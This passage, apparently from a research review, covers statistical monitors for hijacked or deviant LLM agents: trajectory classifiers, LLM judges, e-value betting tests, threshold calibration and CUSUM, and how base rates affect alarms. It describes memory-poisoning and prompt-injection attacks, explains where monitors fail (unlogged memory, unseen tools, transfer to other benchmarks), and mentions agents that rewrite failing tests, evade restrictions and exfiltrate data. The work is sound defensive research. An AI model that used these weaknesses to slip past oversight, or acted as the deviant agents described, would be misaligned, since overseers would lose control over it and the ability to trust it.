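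On held-out runs, TrajAD had a detection rate of 82% and a precision of 83%, compared with 69% and 79% for the same model without the training. With equal numbers of good and damaged runs, this would mean a false-alarm rate of about 17%. This is only an estimate, since the paper doesn't give the rate and its combined score doesn't quite fit these numbers. Training improved fault-finding much more. TrajAD named the right step and described the fault recognizably in 54% of cases, up from 6%. The description is necessary because models in preliminary tests got the step number right about 71% of the time, often without having found the fault. This suggests that the fault's position was partly predictable.

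Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of TrajAD on four of their five domains and tested it on the fifth, the control of simulated bodies. Its combined score for detection was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for the version trained on all five, but it located only 38% of faults instead of 53%. The fifth domain contained the same types of fault, made by the same procedure, so the test doesn't show whether TrajAD would detect other types of fault.

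Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (earlier titled *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*), studies a monitor that looks for one specific order of tool calls. In the attacks it targets, a planted document leads an agent to store a false rule in its memory, such as one to copy every report to an outside address. In a later session, the agent looks up the rule and emails the report to that address. If the agent can read the rule only through a logged tool, the lookup has to come before the email, and it did so in all 289 successful attacks in Leong's main tests.

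A classifier using 19 counts and call-order features separated 1,919 successful attacks from 601 unsuccessful ones with an AUROC of 0.99. Checking only whether a lookup came before an email gave an AUROC of 0.956. But every run in the data involved an attack, so the classifier was not trained or tested on normal runs.

Leong then tested the classifier on 4,160 harmless sessions, in which 13 models could look up something like a deadline and email the team. It flagged 25% of sessions when the lookup was optional and 58% when the instructions required it. It flagged every session with a lookup before an email and no others. The classifier catches about 98% of successful attacks, so with these false-alarm rates an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only 1.7 to 4. Flagging only emails to outside addresses doesn't fix this, because 45% of legitimate emails to clients, vendors and auditors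 still set off the alarm. Leong has withdrawn the earlier recommendation to use the classifier as a first filter.

The log can also lack the detail this monitor needs. When the software around the agent put the stored rule directly into the prompt, no lookup appeared in the log, and the classifier flagged none of 57 successful attacks.

| Monitor | Learns from | Detection | False alarms | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
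| TraceAegis, with DeepSeek-V3 | Normal runs | 93–96% | 3–7% | Baseline |
| Trajectory Guard | Normal runs, with a threshold from synthetic faults | 91% | about 5% | Baseline |
| TrajAD | Normal runs and synthetic faults | 82% | about 17% | Classifier |
| Lookup before email | Successful and unsuccessful attacks | 98% | 25–58% | Classifier |

Each monitor had to detect different deviant behavior, so the rows are not a ranking. Leong's monitor has the highest false-alarm rate partly because it is the only one whose author later tested it on harmless runs chosen to resemble the attack.

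### Making attacks rare

In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, published in October 2026, Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki reviewed eleven evaluations of monitors trained on whole agent trajectories, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard and TrajAD. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Six did not test the monitor on data from a second benchmark or source.

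Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on their own detectors, a reimplementation of one published design, and a released language-model monitor. They did not rerun TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard or TrajAD, so their results are only indirect evidence about those systems. The detectors they trained all learned from attacks as well as harmless runs, so they are classifiers of known deviance.

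The training data came from *AgentDrift* (2026), a set of 12,536 synthetic runs in email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. In the successful attacks, a tool result contains planted instructions and the agent follows them. In a separate group of failed attacks, the agent ignores them. The harmless runs include "hard negatives", which are meant to be difficult to tell from attacks.

The simplest detector is a logistic regression on the ten numbers mentioned in the first section, which describe a run without using tool names. They include the counts listed there, the average and maximum number of arguments per call, and the average and maximum length of the tools' results.

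A second regression adds a count for each tool. A third detector, a small recurrent network, takes the sequence of tool names and the ten numbers as input. A fourth compares the meaning of whole steps, following the design of *DriftNet* (2026), a detector of planted instructions. The last detector uses the words in the full text of the run, including the planted instructions.

Abbasi and colleagues set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacked training runs. The test set had 831 attacked and 825 harmless runs. The last column shows what precision would be if only 2% of runs were attacked.

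| Detector | AUROC | Detection | False alarms | Precision in the test set | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 74% | 5% |
| Ten numbers and tool counts | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 80% | 8% |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% |
| Words | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% | at least 77% |

The same conversion, which a later section explains, lowers precision from 97% to about 37% for TraceAegis in the clinic, from 94% to about 27% for Trajectory Guard, and from 83% to about 9% for TrajAD.

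Precision also depends on which harmless runs the detector sees. The regression with tool counts flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the hard negatives. At 2% attacks, its precision would be 12% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 4% if they were all hard negatives. An overseer can't use a published precision figure without knowing the share of attacks and the kind of harmless runs it is based on.

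The original DriftNet made only 14 false alarms in its own test, and they show what kinds of acceptable new behavior a strong classifier can mistake for an attack. Twelve were in coding and web browsing, where routine security patches and cleanup commands looked like attacks, and opening an unfamiliar site looked the same whether or not the user wanted it. DriftNet gave 12 of the 14 runs a probability above 99% of being attacks, so raising the threshold could not have removed more than a few of the false alarms without missing many real attacks.

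### Taking away the familiar tools

To test how the detector handles tools it has never seen, Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names in the test runs.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False alarms, all known | False alarms, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Ten numbers and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
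| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |
| Tool sequence, trained with gaps | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ranking of the first three detectors reverses as the share of calls going to known tools falls. The detectors that know more about tools lose their advantage somewhere between 78% and 48%, so a company that replaced about half of its agent's tools might do better with the ten numbers.

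The reversal happens because the detectors receive inputs that were absent from their training data. The sequence detector represents any unknown tool by a special marker, but the training runs contained no unknown tools, so it was never trained on that marker. For the regression, a run with only new tools has a count of zero for every known tool. In tests on entirely new domains, these zero counts added 1.7 to 1.9 to the log-odds of an attack for every run, harmless or not, multiplying the odds by five to seven.

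Abbasi and colleagues fixed the sequence detector by replacing a fifth of the tool names in training with the marker, so that it learned to work without them. The last row of the table shows this version of the detector.

The steadiness of the ten numbers is weaker evidence for the detector because it depends partly on two measures of length. Without them, the detector's AUROC fell by 0.11 to 0.22 in new domains. The most influential number was the average length of the tools' results. Results were short even in the harmless steps of attacked runs, which suggests an accident of how the data was generated. An attacker who plants instructions in a tool's result also controls part of that result's length.

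A detector's threshold can fail in a new domain even when the detector still ranks runs well. When Abbasi and colleagues left one domain out of training and tested on it, the detector that compares the meaning of steps still had an AUROC of at least 0.90 in every domain. But its false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 5–11% in three domains, and its detection rate fell from 80% to 35% in banking and 62% in email. Resetting thresholds with 200 unlabeled runs from the new domain helped only partly. It lowered the false-alarm rate of the regression with tool counts to 22–31%, averaged over domains, but at a 2% attack rate the sequence detector then caught only 12–27% of attacks.

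### Moving to another benchmark

AgentDojo, an older benchmark, includes recorded runs of five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 of these runs in which an attack succeeded and 392 with no attack. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. All the figures below are AUROCs.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo | Trained and tested on AgentDojo |
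|---|---|---|---|
| Ten numbers | 0.830 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Ten numbers and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Tool sequence | 0.936 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Meaning of steps | 0.998 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Words | 0.999 | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The last column shows that detectors can learn to recognize AgentDojo's attacks, so the failure is mainly due to what these detectors learned from AgentDrift. This is less clear for the ten numbers, which are fairly weak predictors on AgentDojo even with training.

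The word-based detector shows how such a failure can happen. In AgentDrift, the word "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary harmless runs but only 5% of attacked ones, because each group was generated from its own template. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appears in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no run without an attack, so searching for them separates these two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also appear in 95% of unsuccessful attacks, where the agent did nothing wrong. The detector had mostly learned to recognize planted text rather than hijacked agents.

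These tests support some earlier claims. The detectors lost little accuracy on new tasks with familiar tools, and the reimplementation of DriftNet's design had an F-1 score of 0.973 on unseen tasks, close to the published 0.983. But the same detector, which worked on new domains within AgentDrift, did no better than chance on AgentDojo. TrajAD's good result in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that it would work on runs from another source.

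Trajectory Guard's claim to generalize has even less support, because its test included no harmless runs. When the regression with tool counts was transferred to AgentDojo, it flagged 22.5% of attacked runs and 22.4% of harmless ones, and a test like Trajectory Guard's would have produced only the first number. TraceAegis's figures may well hold for agents with fixed workflows and familiar tools, but it would flag every run that uses a new tool, because no unit containing that tool has occurred before.

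The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks, tasks and definitions of a successful attack, so Abbasi and colleagues can't tell which difference caused the failure. They also tested transfer in only one direction. They didn't test a baseline built from AgentDrift's normal runs, which might have done no better on AgentDojo, where nearly all the tools would have been new to it.

### Asking a language model to judge each action

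AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, needs no training runs. After each step, a language model reads the user's request and everything the agent has done, then judges whether the newest step serves a goal the user didn't set. If any step does, AlignmentCheck flags the run. The model gets the tool names and arguments but not the results, so it never reads instructions planted in those results. AlignmentCheck tries to judge directly whether the user would object to an action, rather than measuring how unusual the action is, as a baseline does.

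Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck with two language models.

| Model and benchmark | AUROC | Detection | False alarms | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDrift | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 0.930 | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 0.934 | 88% | 4% | 32% |

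On AgentDrift, the judge ranked runs worse than the trained regression with tool counts. On AgentDojo, it did far better than anything trained on AgentDrift, though Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, which may inflate this result. The judge also depends on informative tool names, because hiding them lowered Llama's AUROC on AgentDrift to 0.765.

The judge was better than the word-based detector at telling unsuccessful attacks from successful ones. On AgentDojo, it flagged 6% of unsuccessful attacks with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 21% with Llama, while the word-based detector trained on AgentDojo flagged 31%. But at a 2% attack rate, most of the judge's alarms would still be false, except possibly with Claude on AgentDojo, where the uncertainty range for precision is 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, Claude with the same instructions flagged nearly a third of harmless runs, so an overseer would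 have to measure the judge's false-alarm rate on their own agent before relying on it.

This kind of judge is well suited to detecting hijacking because the attacker's goal usually has nothing to do with the user's. But an agent that rewrites a failing test so that it passes is still working on the user's task, and a judge that looks for foreign goals could easily fail to flag it. Judges have also done poorly at recognizing runs that only appear to succeed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) cites a study of customer-service tasks that tried five judges with five styles of prompt each, and no combination had an AUROC above 0.65. The paper itself is about omissions, which are hard to see because the rest of the run looks ordinary. It looks for them by comparing each step with a baseline built only from successful runs.

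## Adding up evidence during a run and setting the alarm threshold

A monitor that can stop a run has to compare its score with the threshold after every action, so small chances of a false alarm add up over the run. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that 20 independent checks, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, give an acceptable run a 64% chance of at least one.

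*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) measured how often repeated testing causes false alarms in a common method for detecting changes in a language model that grades another system's output. After each new observation, the monitor ran a standard significance test at the 5% level on the most recent data. It raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. On streams with a real change, 16 of its 60 detections came before the change. A false alarm becomes more likely the longer the monitor runs. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking a p-value is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

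Dividing the 5% among the checks would solve this if the overseer knew their number in advance, but agents' runs vary in length. It would also be stricter than necessary, because scores at neighboring steps tend to be similar.

### Betting against normal behavior

A method that works for runs of any length treats monitoring as gambling. *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each new observation at odds that are fair or worse if a hypothesis is true. Here the hypothesis is that the agent is behaving normally. No betting strategy makes money on average from a normal agent, so a large fortune is evidence that the agent isn't normal.

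An *e-value* is the payoff per dollar of one such bet. It can't be negative, and its average under normal behavior is at most 1. If the gambler bets the whole fortune each time, the wealth after $t$ actions is the product of the payoffs, $M_t = E_1 E_2 \cdots E_t$. When the odds are exactly fair at every step, given everything that has happened so far, this product is a *test martingale*. Ville's inequality then limits how often a normal agent can make the gambler rich:

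$$\Pr\left(M_t \geq 1/\alpha \ \text{ at any step } t\right) \ \leq\ \alpha.$$

A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $100 therefore flags at most 1% of normal runs, however long they are. If the wealth reached $100 in more than 1% of normal runs, a gambler who stopped as soon as that happened would finish with more than $1 on average, which is impossible at fair odds.

The coding agent normally makes external calls in 1% of steps. If the gambler suspects that the true figure is 5%, each dollar bet returns $5 (0.05/0.01) when the agent makes an external call and about $0.96 (0.95/0.99) when it does anything else. These odds are fair at the normal 1% rate because the expected return per dollar is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1.

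| Step | Action | Payoff per dollar | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | 0.96 | $0.96 |
| 2 | Search | 0.96 | $0.92 |
| 3 | External call | 5 | $4.60 |
| 4 | Write | 0.96 | $4.42 |
| 5 | External call | 5 | $22.09 |
| 6 | External call | 5 | $110.45 |

A monitor with a 5% limit on false alarms would raise the alarm at $20, after the fifth action. With a 1% limit, it would do so at $100, after the sixth. The logarithm of the wealth is the same running total of $\ln(r(a)/q(a))$ as in the earlier sequential test, and $100 corresponds to 4.6 nats. Ville's inequality gives a threshold for that total without knowing the length of the run.

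The threshold is conservative in this example because the wealth jumps fivefold at a time and usually overshoots $100, so fewer than 1% of normal runs set off the alarm. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how to find a lower threshold for runs with a known maximum length, if the overseer can compute the relevant probabilities under normal behavior.

### How long it takes to detect a change in policy

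Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, use bets of this kind to check whether agents in a simulated game follow a specified policy. The payoff is the probability of the agent's action under a suspected alternative, divided by its probability under the specified policy in the same state. If the agent follows the alternative and its behavior has settled into a stable pattern, the average number of steps before the alarm is at most

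$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha) + C}{\bar{D}},$$

where $\bar{D}$ is the KL divergence per step, averaged over the states the agent visits, and $C$ is the largest amount by which one action can change the logarithm of the wealth. For the coding agent this gives (4.6 + 1.6)/0.0413, or about 150 steps.

Smaller deviations take much longer to detect. In each row of the next table, the agent's excess over the normal 1% is half that of the row above.

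| External calls by the deviant agent | Divergence per step (nats) | Steps to gain 4.6 nats on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0413 | 110 |
| 3% | 0.0132 | 350 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 1,200 |
| 1.5% | 0.0011 | 4,200 |

Halving the excess multiplies detection time by 3.1 to 3.6 here, and by nearly four once the excess is small. Detection time then grows as the inverse square of the deviation. Gauthier and colleagues found this inverse-square growth in a simulated soccer game on a small grid, where an attacker mixed its usual strategy with a more timid one. As they reduced the share of timid play, $\varepsilon$, detection times grew as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

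The table assumes that the gambler guesses the right alternative. A gambler who bets on 5% will lose money over time if the agent makes external calls in only 2% of steps, even though that is twice the normal rate. Dividing the dollar equally among several gamblers with different guesses and adding up their fortunes solves this problem. The combined bet is still fair, so Ville's inequality still applies to the total. With four gamblers, one for each row of the table, the total is always at least a quarter of what the best of them would have had by betting the whole dollar. Splitting the dollar therefore lowers the logarithm of the fortune by at most $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats, which takes about 34 extra steps to make up if the agent makes external calls 5% of the time.

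Gauthier and colleagues tested such a mixture on a simulated predator that was supposed to move at random but had some tendency to chase its prey. The monitor wasn't given the strength of this tendency, but detection times still followed the inverse-square rule. Monitoring several agents adds little delay. For $n$ agents, raising the threshold to $n/\alpha$ keeps the chance of any false alarm below $\alpha$. With 20 copies of the coding agent, the threshold rises to $2,000, which delays detection by about 70 steps.

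### When the odds come from a rough baseline

The method requires fair odds, and Gauthier and colleagues list the need to know the target policy as a limitation. It suits an overseer who can read a reference policy's probabilities. With a rough baseline, the false-alarm guarantee can fail completely. Suppose the baseline rate of external calls is 1% of steps, but the true rate in normal runs is 3%. The gambler who bets on 5% then makes money from normal behavior, and nearly every normal run will set off the alarm if it lasts long enough.

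An overseer who knows only that the rate of external calls is at most 2% can set the odds for exactly 2%. An external call then pays $2.50 per dollar bet, and any other action pays $0.97. The bet is fair if the rate is 2% and loses money on average if the rate is lower, so the guarantee still holds. But detecting the agent that makes external calls in 5% of steps takes about 280 steps instead of 110.

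The odds also have to be fair at every step given what came before, and a correct average rate doesn't ensure this. Suppose the normal agent makes external calls in 1% of steps overall, but always in groups of four, because it opens several pages of documentation at a time. One group multiplies the wealth by 625. If the first group comes within about the first 45 steps, it sets off the alarm at $100. This alone causes false alarms in 11% of normal runs, even though the baseline's average rate is exactly right. Overseers who can't rule out such patterns need another way to set the threshold.

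### Setting the threshold from past runs

The alternative is to set the threshold from past acceptable runs, which works even if the baseline is wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest score in each of these runs. A new run sets off the alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, so only one number per run matters, however often the score is checked.

The calibration runs might by chance be unusually uneventful, which would make the threshold too low. The overseer therefore chooses two numbers: $\alpha$, the highest tolerable false-alarm rate, and $\delta$, the acceptable risk that the real rate is higher than that. Even if the threshold is the highest score in all $n$ runs, the risk that it is too low can be as large as $(1-\alpha)^n$. For this to be no more than $\delta$, the number of acceptable runs must satisfy

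$$n \ \geq\ \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Highest tolerable false-alarm rate | Acceptable runs needed, with $\delta$ = 5% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With only the minimum number of runs, a single odd run sets the threshold. More runs let the overseer choose a less extreme score as the threshold. In two of Gao's experiments, which used an equivalent rule, the threshold for 5% false alarms was the highest of 69 scores in one and the 12th highest of 372 in the other. With too few runs, no finite threshold meets the requirement, so the monitor never raises an alarm. This happened in an experiment on web-browsing agents, where 23 independent calibration tasks had acceptable runs. Gao rightly reports this as an abstention rather than a success at avoiding false alarms.

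The runs have to be independent, so ten attempts at one task don't count as ten runs. They also have to be acceptable. If one of 299 runs was deviant and nobody noticed, it may well have the highest score, and the monitor then won't flag any later run that scores no higher.

A monitor can meet the requirement on false alarms and still miss deviant behavior. One of Gao's monitors used a language model's internal activations to predict whether an agent would follow planted instructions. It ranked attempts with an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold intended to give 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed them.

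### E-valuator: comparing good and bad runs

E-valuator, the method of Sadhuka and colleagues, combines this kind of threshold with a score that accumulates evidence. It starts from a verifier, usually a language model, that estimates after each action how likely the run is to end in a correct answer. Flagging a run when this estimate falls below 1% doesn't limit false alarms to 1% of successful runs, even if the estimates are perfectly accurate. Suppose a verifier correctly gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance of success and the rest a 50% chance. About half of all successful runs then come from the first group, so the false alarm rate is about 50%.

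E-valuator instead asks whether the sequence of estimates $s_1, \ldots, s_t$ looks more like those from failed runs or those from successful ones:

$$M_t = \frac{f_{\text{fail}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}{f_{\text{success}}(s_1, \ldots, s_t)}.$$

If both densities were known, $M_t$ would be the wealth of a gambler with the best possible bets, and $1/\alpha$ would be a valid threshold. In practice, E-valuator trains a simple classifier for each step on labeled past runs. If the classifier gives the run a chance $g_t$ of success, and a share $\pi$ of past runs succeeded, the estimated ratio is

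$$\hat{M}_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 80% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance of success, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16. Ville's threshold may fail because the ratio is only an estimate. E-valuator therefore trains the classifiers on half of the labeled runs and sets the threshold from the highest ratios in the successful runs of the other half.

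Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on three sets of mathematics problems and three of general, medical and academic questions. Two of the agents, Aviary and OctoTools, called tools, and the third was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. E-valuator's false-alarm rate stayed within the chosen limit on all six datasets. No other method that stayed within the limit caught more failed runs. These are the results for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, with a limit of 40% on false alarms:

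| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag when the verifier's estimate falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's estimate, with a threshold from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The variant of Ville's threshold exceeded its limit on four of the six datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios. E-valuator was also faster on most datasets. On one set of math problems, with a limit of 30%, it flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

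A false-alarm limit of 30% or 40% may make sense for saving computation, but it is far too loose for an alarm that a person has to investigate. The verifiers were weak, with AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.70. Better ones should allow stricter limits, but stricter limits require more data. The average false-alarm rate can be as high as $\alpha + \delta$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was nine-tenths of that total and $\delta$ was one-tenth. With that split, a total of 1% requires 765 successful runs for the threshold and about as many more for the classifiers.

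On the same mathematics problems, many of E-valuator's alarms came right after the first action, so it may be partly detecting difficult problems. That helps predict failure but would cause false alarms in a monitor for deviance. Training its classifiers also requires bad runs. Failed runs are plentiful, but an overseer may have hardly any deviant ones. The overseer could still use E-valuator's threshold step with another score, such as average surprise over the last ten actions, because that step needs only acceptable runs.

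### One threshold for every step

Schirmer and colleagues dispense with the classifiers. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed value, which they set from labeled runs in one of two ways. The stricter way limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set, as E-valuator does. The other controls only the average over all the calibration sets the overseer might have drawn. If the threshold would flag $k$ of the $n$ acceptable calibration runs, it requires

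$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \ \leq\ \alpha.$$

For a 1% limit on false alarms, 99 runs are enough if the threshold flags none of them. But the real false-alarm rate would exceed 1% for 37% of such calibration sets, and it would exceed 3% for about one set in 20. An overseer who will calibrate only once has good reason to prefer the stricter guarantee, which requires 299 runs.

In tests on math solutions written by Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the single threshold with the stricter guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator. It flagged them about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator did. The single threshold was also earlier on two datasets of harmful conversations and responses, though each method caught more than the other on one of the two. The timing comparison includes, for each method, only the bad runs it caught, so a method that also catches late failures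 looks slower.

These results seem to conflict with the HotpotQA table, where nearly the same method (a threshold from past runs, applied to the verifier's estimate) caught less than half as many failures as E-valuator. The quality of the scores most likely explains the difference. In mathematics, Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to judge individual steps, so one bad score may be strong evidence. The verifier on HotpotQA was a general language model with an AUROC of 0.65, and its scores may have been useful only when combined.

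A monitor with a rough baseline is usually in the second situation. In the example with 1% and 5% external calls, the highest surprise in a run is useless, because 96% of normal 320-step runs contain at least one external call. Adding up surprise over the run catches about 93% of deviant runs with very few false alarms.

The overseer can also set the fixed threshold to guarantee a detection rate instead of a false-alarm rate, though E-valuator as tested doesn't guarantee a detection rate. This requires calibrating on deviant runs and accepting however many false alarms result. For rare kinds of deviance, the runs needed for calibration won't exist.

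Both methods assume that future runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, considers this hard to justify in deployment, because users adapt to earlier responses, sources of information change, and developers update the models. Even a change of tasks can be enough. In Gao's experiment with planted instructions, 100 calibration cases gave a threshold that should have kept false alarms below 10%. On new tasks, with the same agent and software, the monitor wrongly flagged 14 of 75 cases, or 18.7%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a result this high would have had a probability of only about 0.2%. (The next section covers what an overseer can do when conditions change.)

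### Agents that run without end

Some agents, such as one that answers a company's support requests all year, have no natural end to a run. Ville's threshold still limits false alarms for them, but the gambler's wealth shrinks toward zero while the agent behaves normally. In the example with 1% and 5% external calls, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.025 per normal step on average. If the agent starts to deviate after 10,000 steps, the gambler needs about 6,000 more steps just to get back to $1.

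The *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$G_t = \max\bigl(0,\ G_{t-1} + z_t\bigr), \qquad \text{alarm when } G_t \geq h.$$

In the simplest case, $z_t$ is the log-likelihood ratio of the latest action. An external call then adds 1.61 to the total and any other action subtracts 0.04, but the total never drops below zero, so long periods of normal behavior no longer delay the alarm. A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so it can't keep false alarms to 1% of endless runs. The usual measure is therefore the average number of normal steps before a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that methods that do limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

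With log-likelihood ratios, a threshold of $h = \ln \gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ steps between false alarms. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, restates a classical result that the average delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln \gamma}{D(d \,\|\, p)},$$

and that no other method with equally rare false alarms can be much faster when $\gamma$ is large. For the coding agent, an average of 100,000 steps between false alarms means a delay of about 280 steps. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only 56 steps. A company running 100 such agents would still get a false alarm about once every 1,000 steps per agent, so it might well want that tenfold improvement.

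If the overseer doesn't know the true probabilities, $z_t$ can be the surprise under a rough baseline minus a reference value, such as the midpoint used earlier for the sequential test. Itkin shows how to predict the performance of such a score. If $\omega$ is the positive number for which $e^{\omega z}$ averages 1 in normal behavior, and $\bar{z}$ is the average of $z$ in deviant behavior, the delay is about $\ln \gamma / (\omega \bar{z})$.

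For the poor four-action baseline, whose midpoint is 1.237 nats, $\omega$ is 1.77. With 100,000 steps between false alarms, the delay is about 295 steps, 6% longer than with the true probabilities. *E-detectors* (2022) also extends the betting approach to this setting and includes mixtures for changes of unknown size.

This result depends on an accurate reference value. An overseer with no deviant runs has to set it to the normal average plus half of the smallest increase worth detecting. If they estimate the normal average from only 100 steps, there is a 37% chance that those steps contain no external call, which would make the estimate 0.011 nats too low. With the same threshold, the guaranteed average between false alarms would then fall from 100,000 steps to about 1,900. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) used a CUSUM to monitor AI models in mobile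 networks, and also had more false alarms than intended when the calibration period was short.

Detection is much harder on real data than in these examples. Itkin tested detectors that process a language model's output one token at a time and flag when the model starts making things up. At an average of 100 tokens between false alarms, the theoretical minimum delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detector took 11 to 13 tokens when it succeeded, but it caught fewer than a third of the cases. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Itkin attributes much of the gap to the score, which captured less than a quarter of the information available in the features.

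*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested CUSUM and other detectors on changes in a series of sessions with language models. With false alarms held to 5%, the best detector found only 6.7% of the changes. In a second study, on longer dialogues, the detectors that could be calibrated found at most 11% of changes within 33 turns. Ville's threshold for 5% false alarms is 3 nats, and reaching it in 33 turns takes about 0.09 nats of evidence per turn. The coding agent provides less than half that when it makes five times its usual number of external calls.

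## What an alarm is worth when deviance is rare and novelty is common

A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if deviance is rare. Suppose an agent completes a million runs, of which 100 are deviant and 999,900 are acceptable. A monitor that catches 90% of the deviant runs and wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones will raise 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms will be real.

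### The arithmetic of rare deviance

The base rate is the share of all runs that are deviant before any monitor has looked at them. An alarm multiplies the odds of deviance by the ratio of the monitor's two rates:

$$\frac{\text{real alarms}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{\text{base rate}}{1-\text{base rate}} \times \frac{\text{detection rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

In the example the ratio is 90, which is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999. The same formula gave the earlier precision figures, which assumed that 2% of runs are attacks. The detector that used the sequence of tools has a ratio of about 15, so 24% of its alarms are real at that rate, but only about 1 alarm in 660 is real if 1 run in 10,000 is an attack.

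The argument comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what a break-in detector can do. The fallacy is judging an alarm by how good the detector is while ignoring how rare break-ins are. A later version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, adds that the necessary false-alarm rate may sometimes be too low to achieve.

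The next table keeps the detection rate at 90% and assumes that a person needs 15 minutes to review an alarm.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review | Hours per deviant run found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% | 2,522 | 28 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8% | 272 | 3 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 47% | 48 | 0.5 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% | 25 | 0.3 |

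In the top row, catching every deviant run instead of 90% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to a tenth of its value would raise that share ninefold.

Deviance may be even rarer than this. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's own monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in less than 0.01% of its outputs and transferring data without authorization in less than 0.0002%. These figures are only a rough guide to the base rate for runs, because one run can contain many outputs and the figures leave out whatever the monitoring missed. But if 1 run in 500,000 included an unauthorized transfer, fewer than 2% of alarms would be real even at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

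An overseer will also struggle to show that a false-alarm rate is this low. Under the rule for setting thresholds from past runs, the overseer needs about 30,000 independent acceptable runs to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.01%. If 1 in 10,000 runs is deviant, an unchecked set of 30,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one deviant run, which could make the threshold too high. To prevent this, the overseer only needs to check the highest-scoring runs, remove any deviant ones and add new runs to bring the total back to 30,000.

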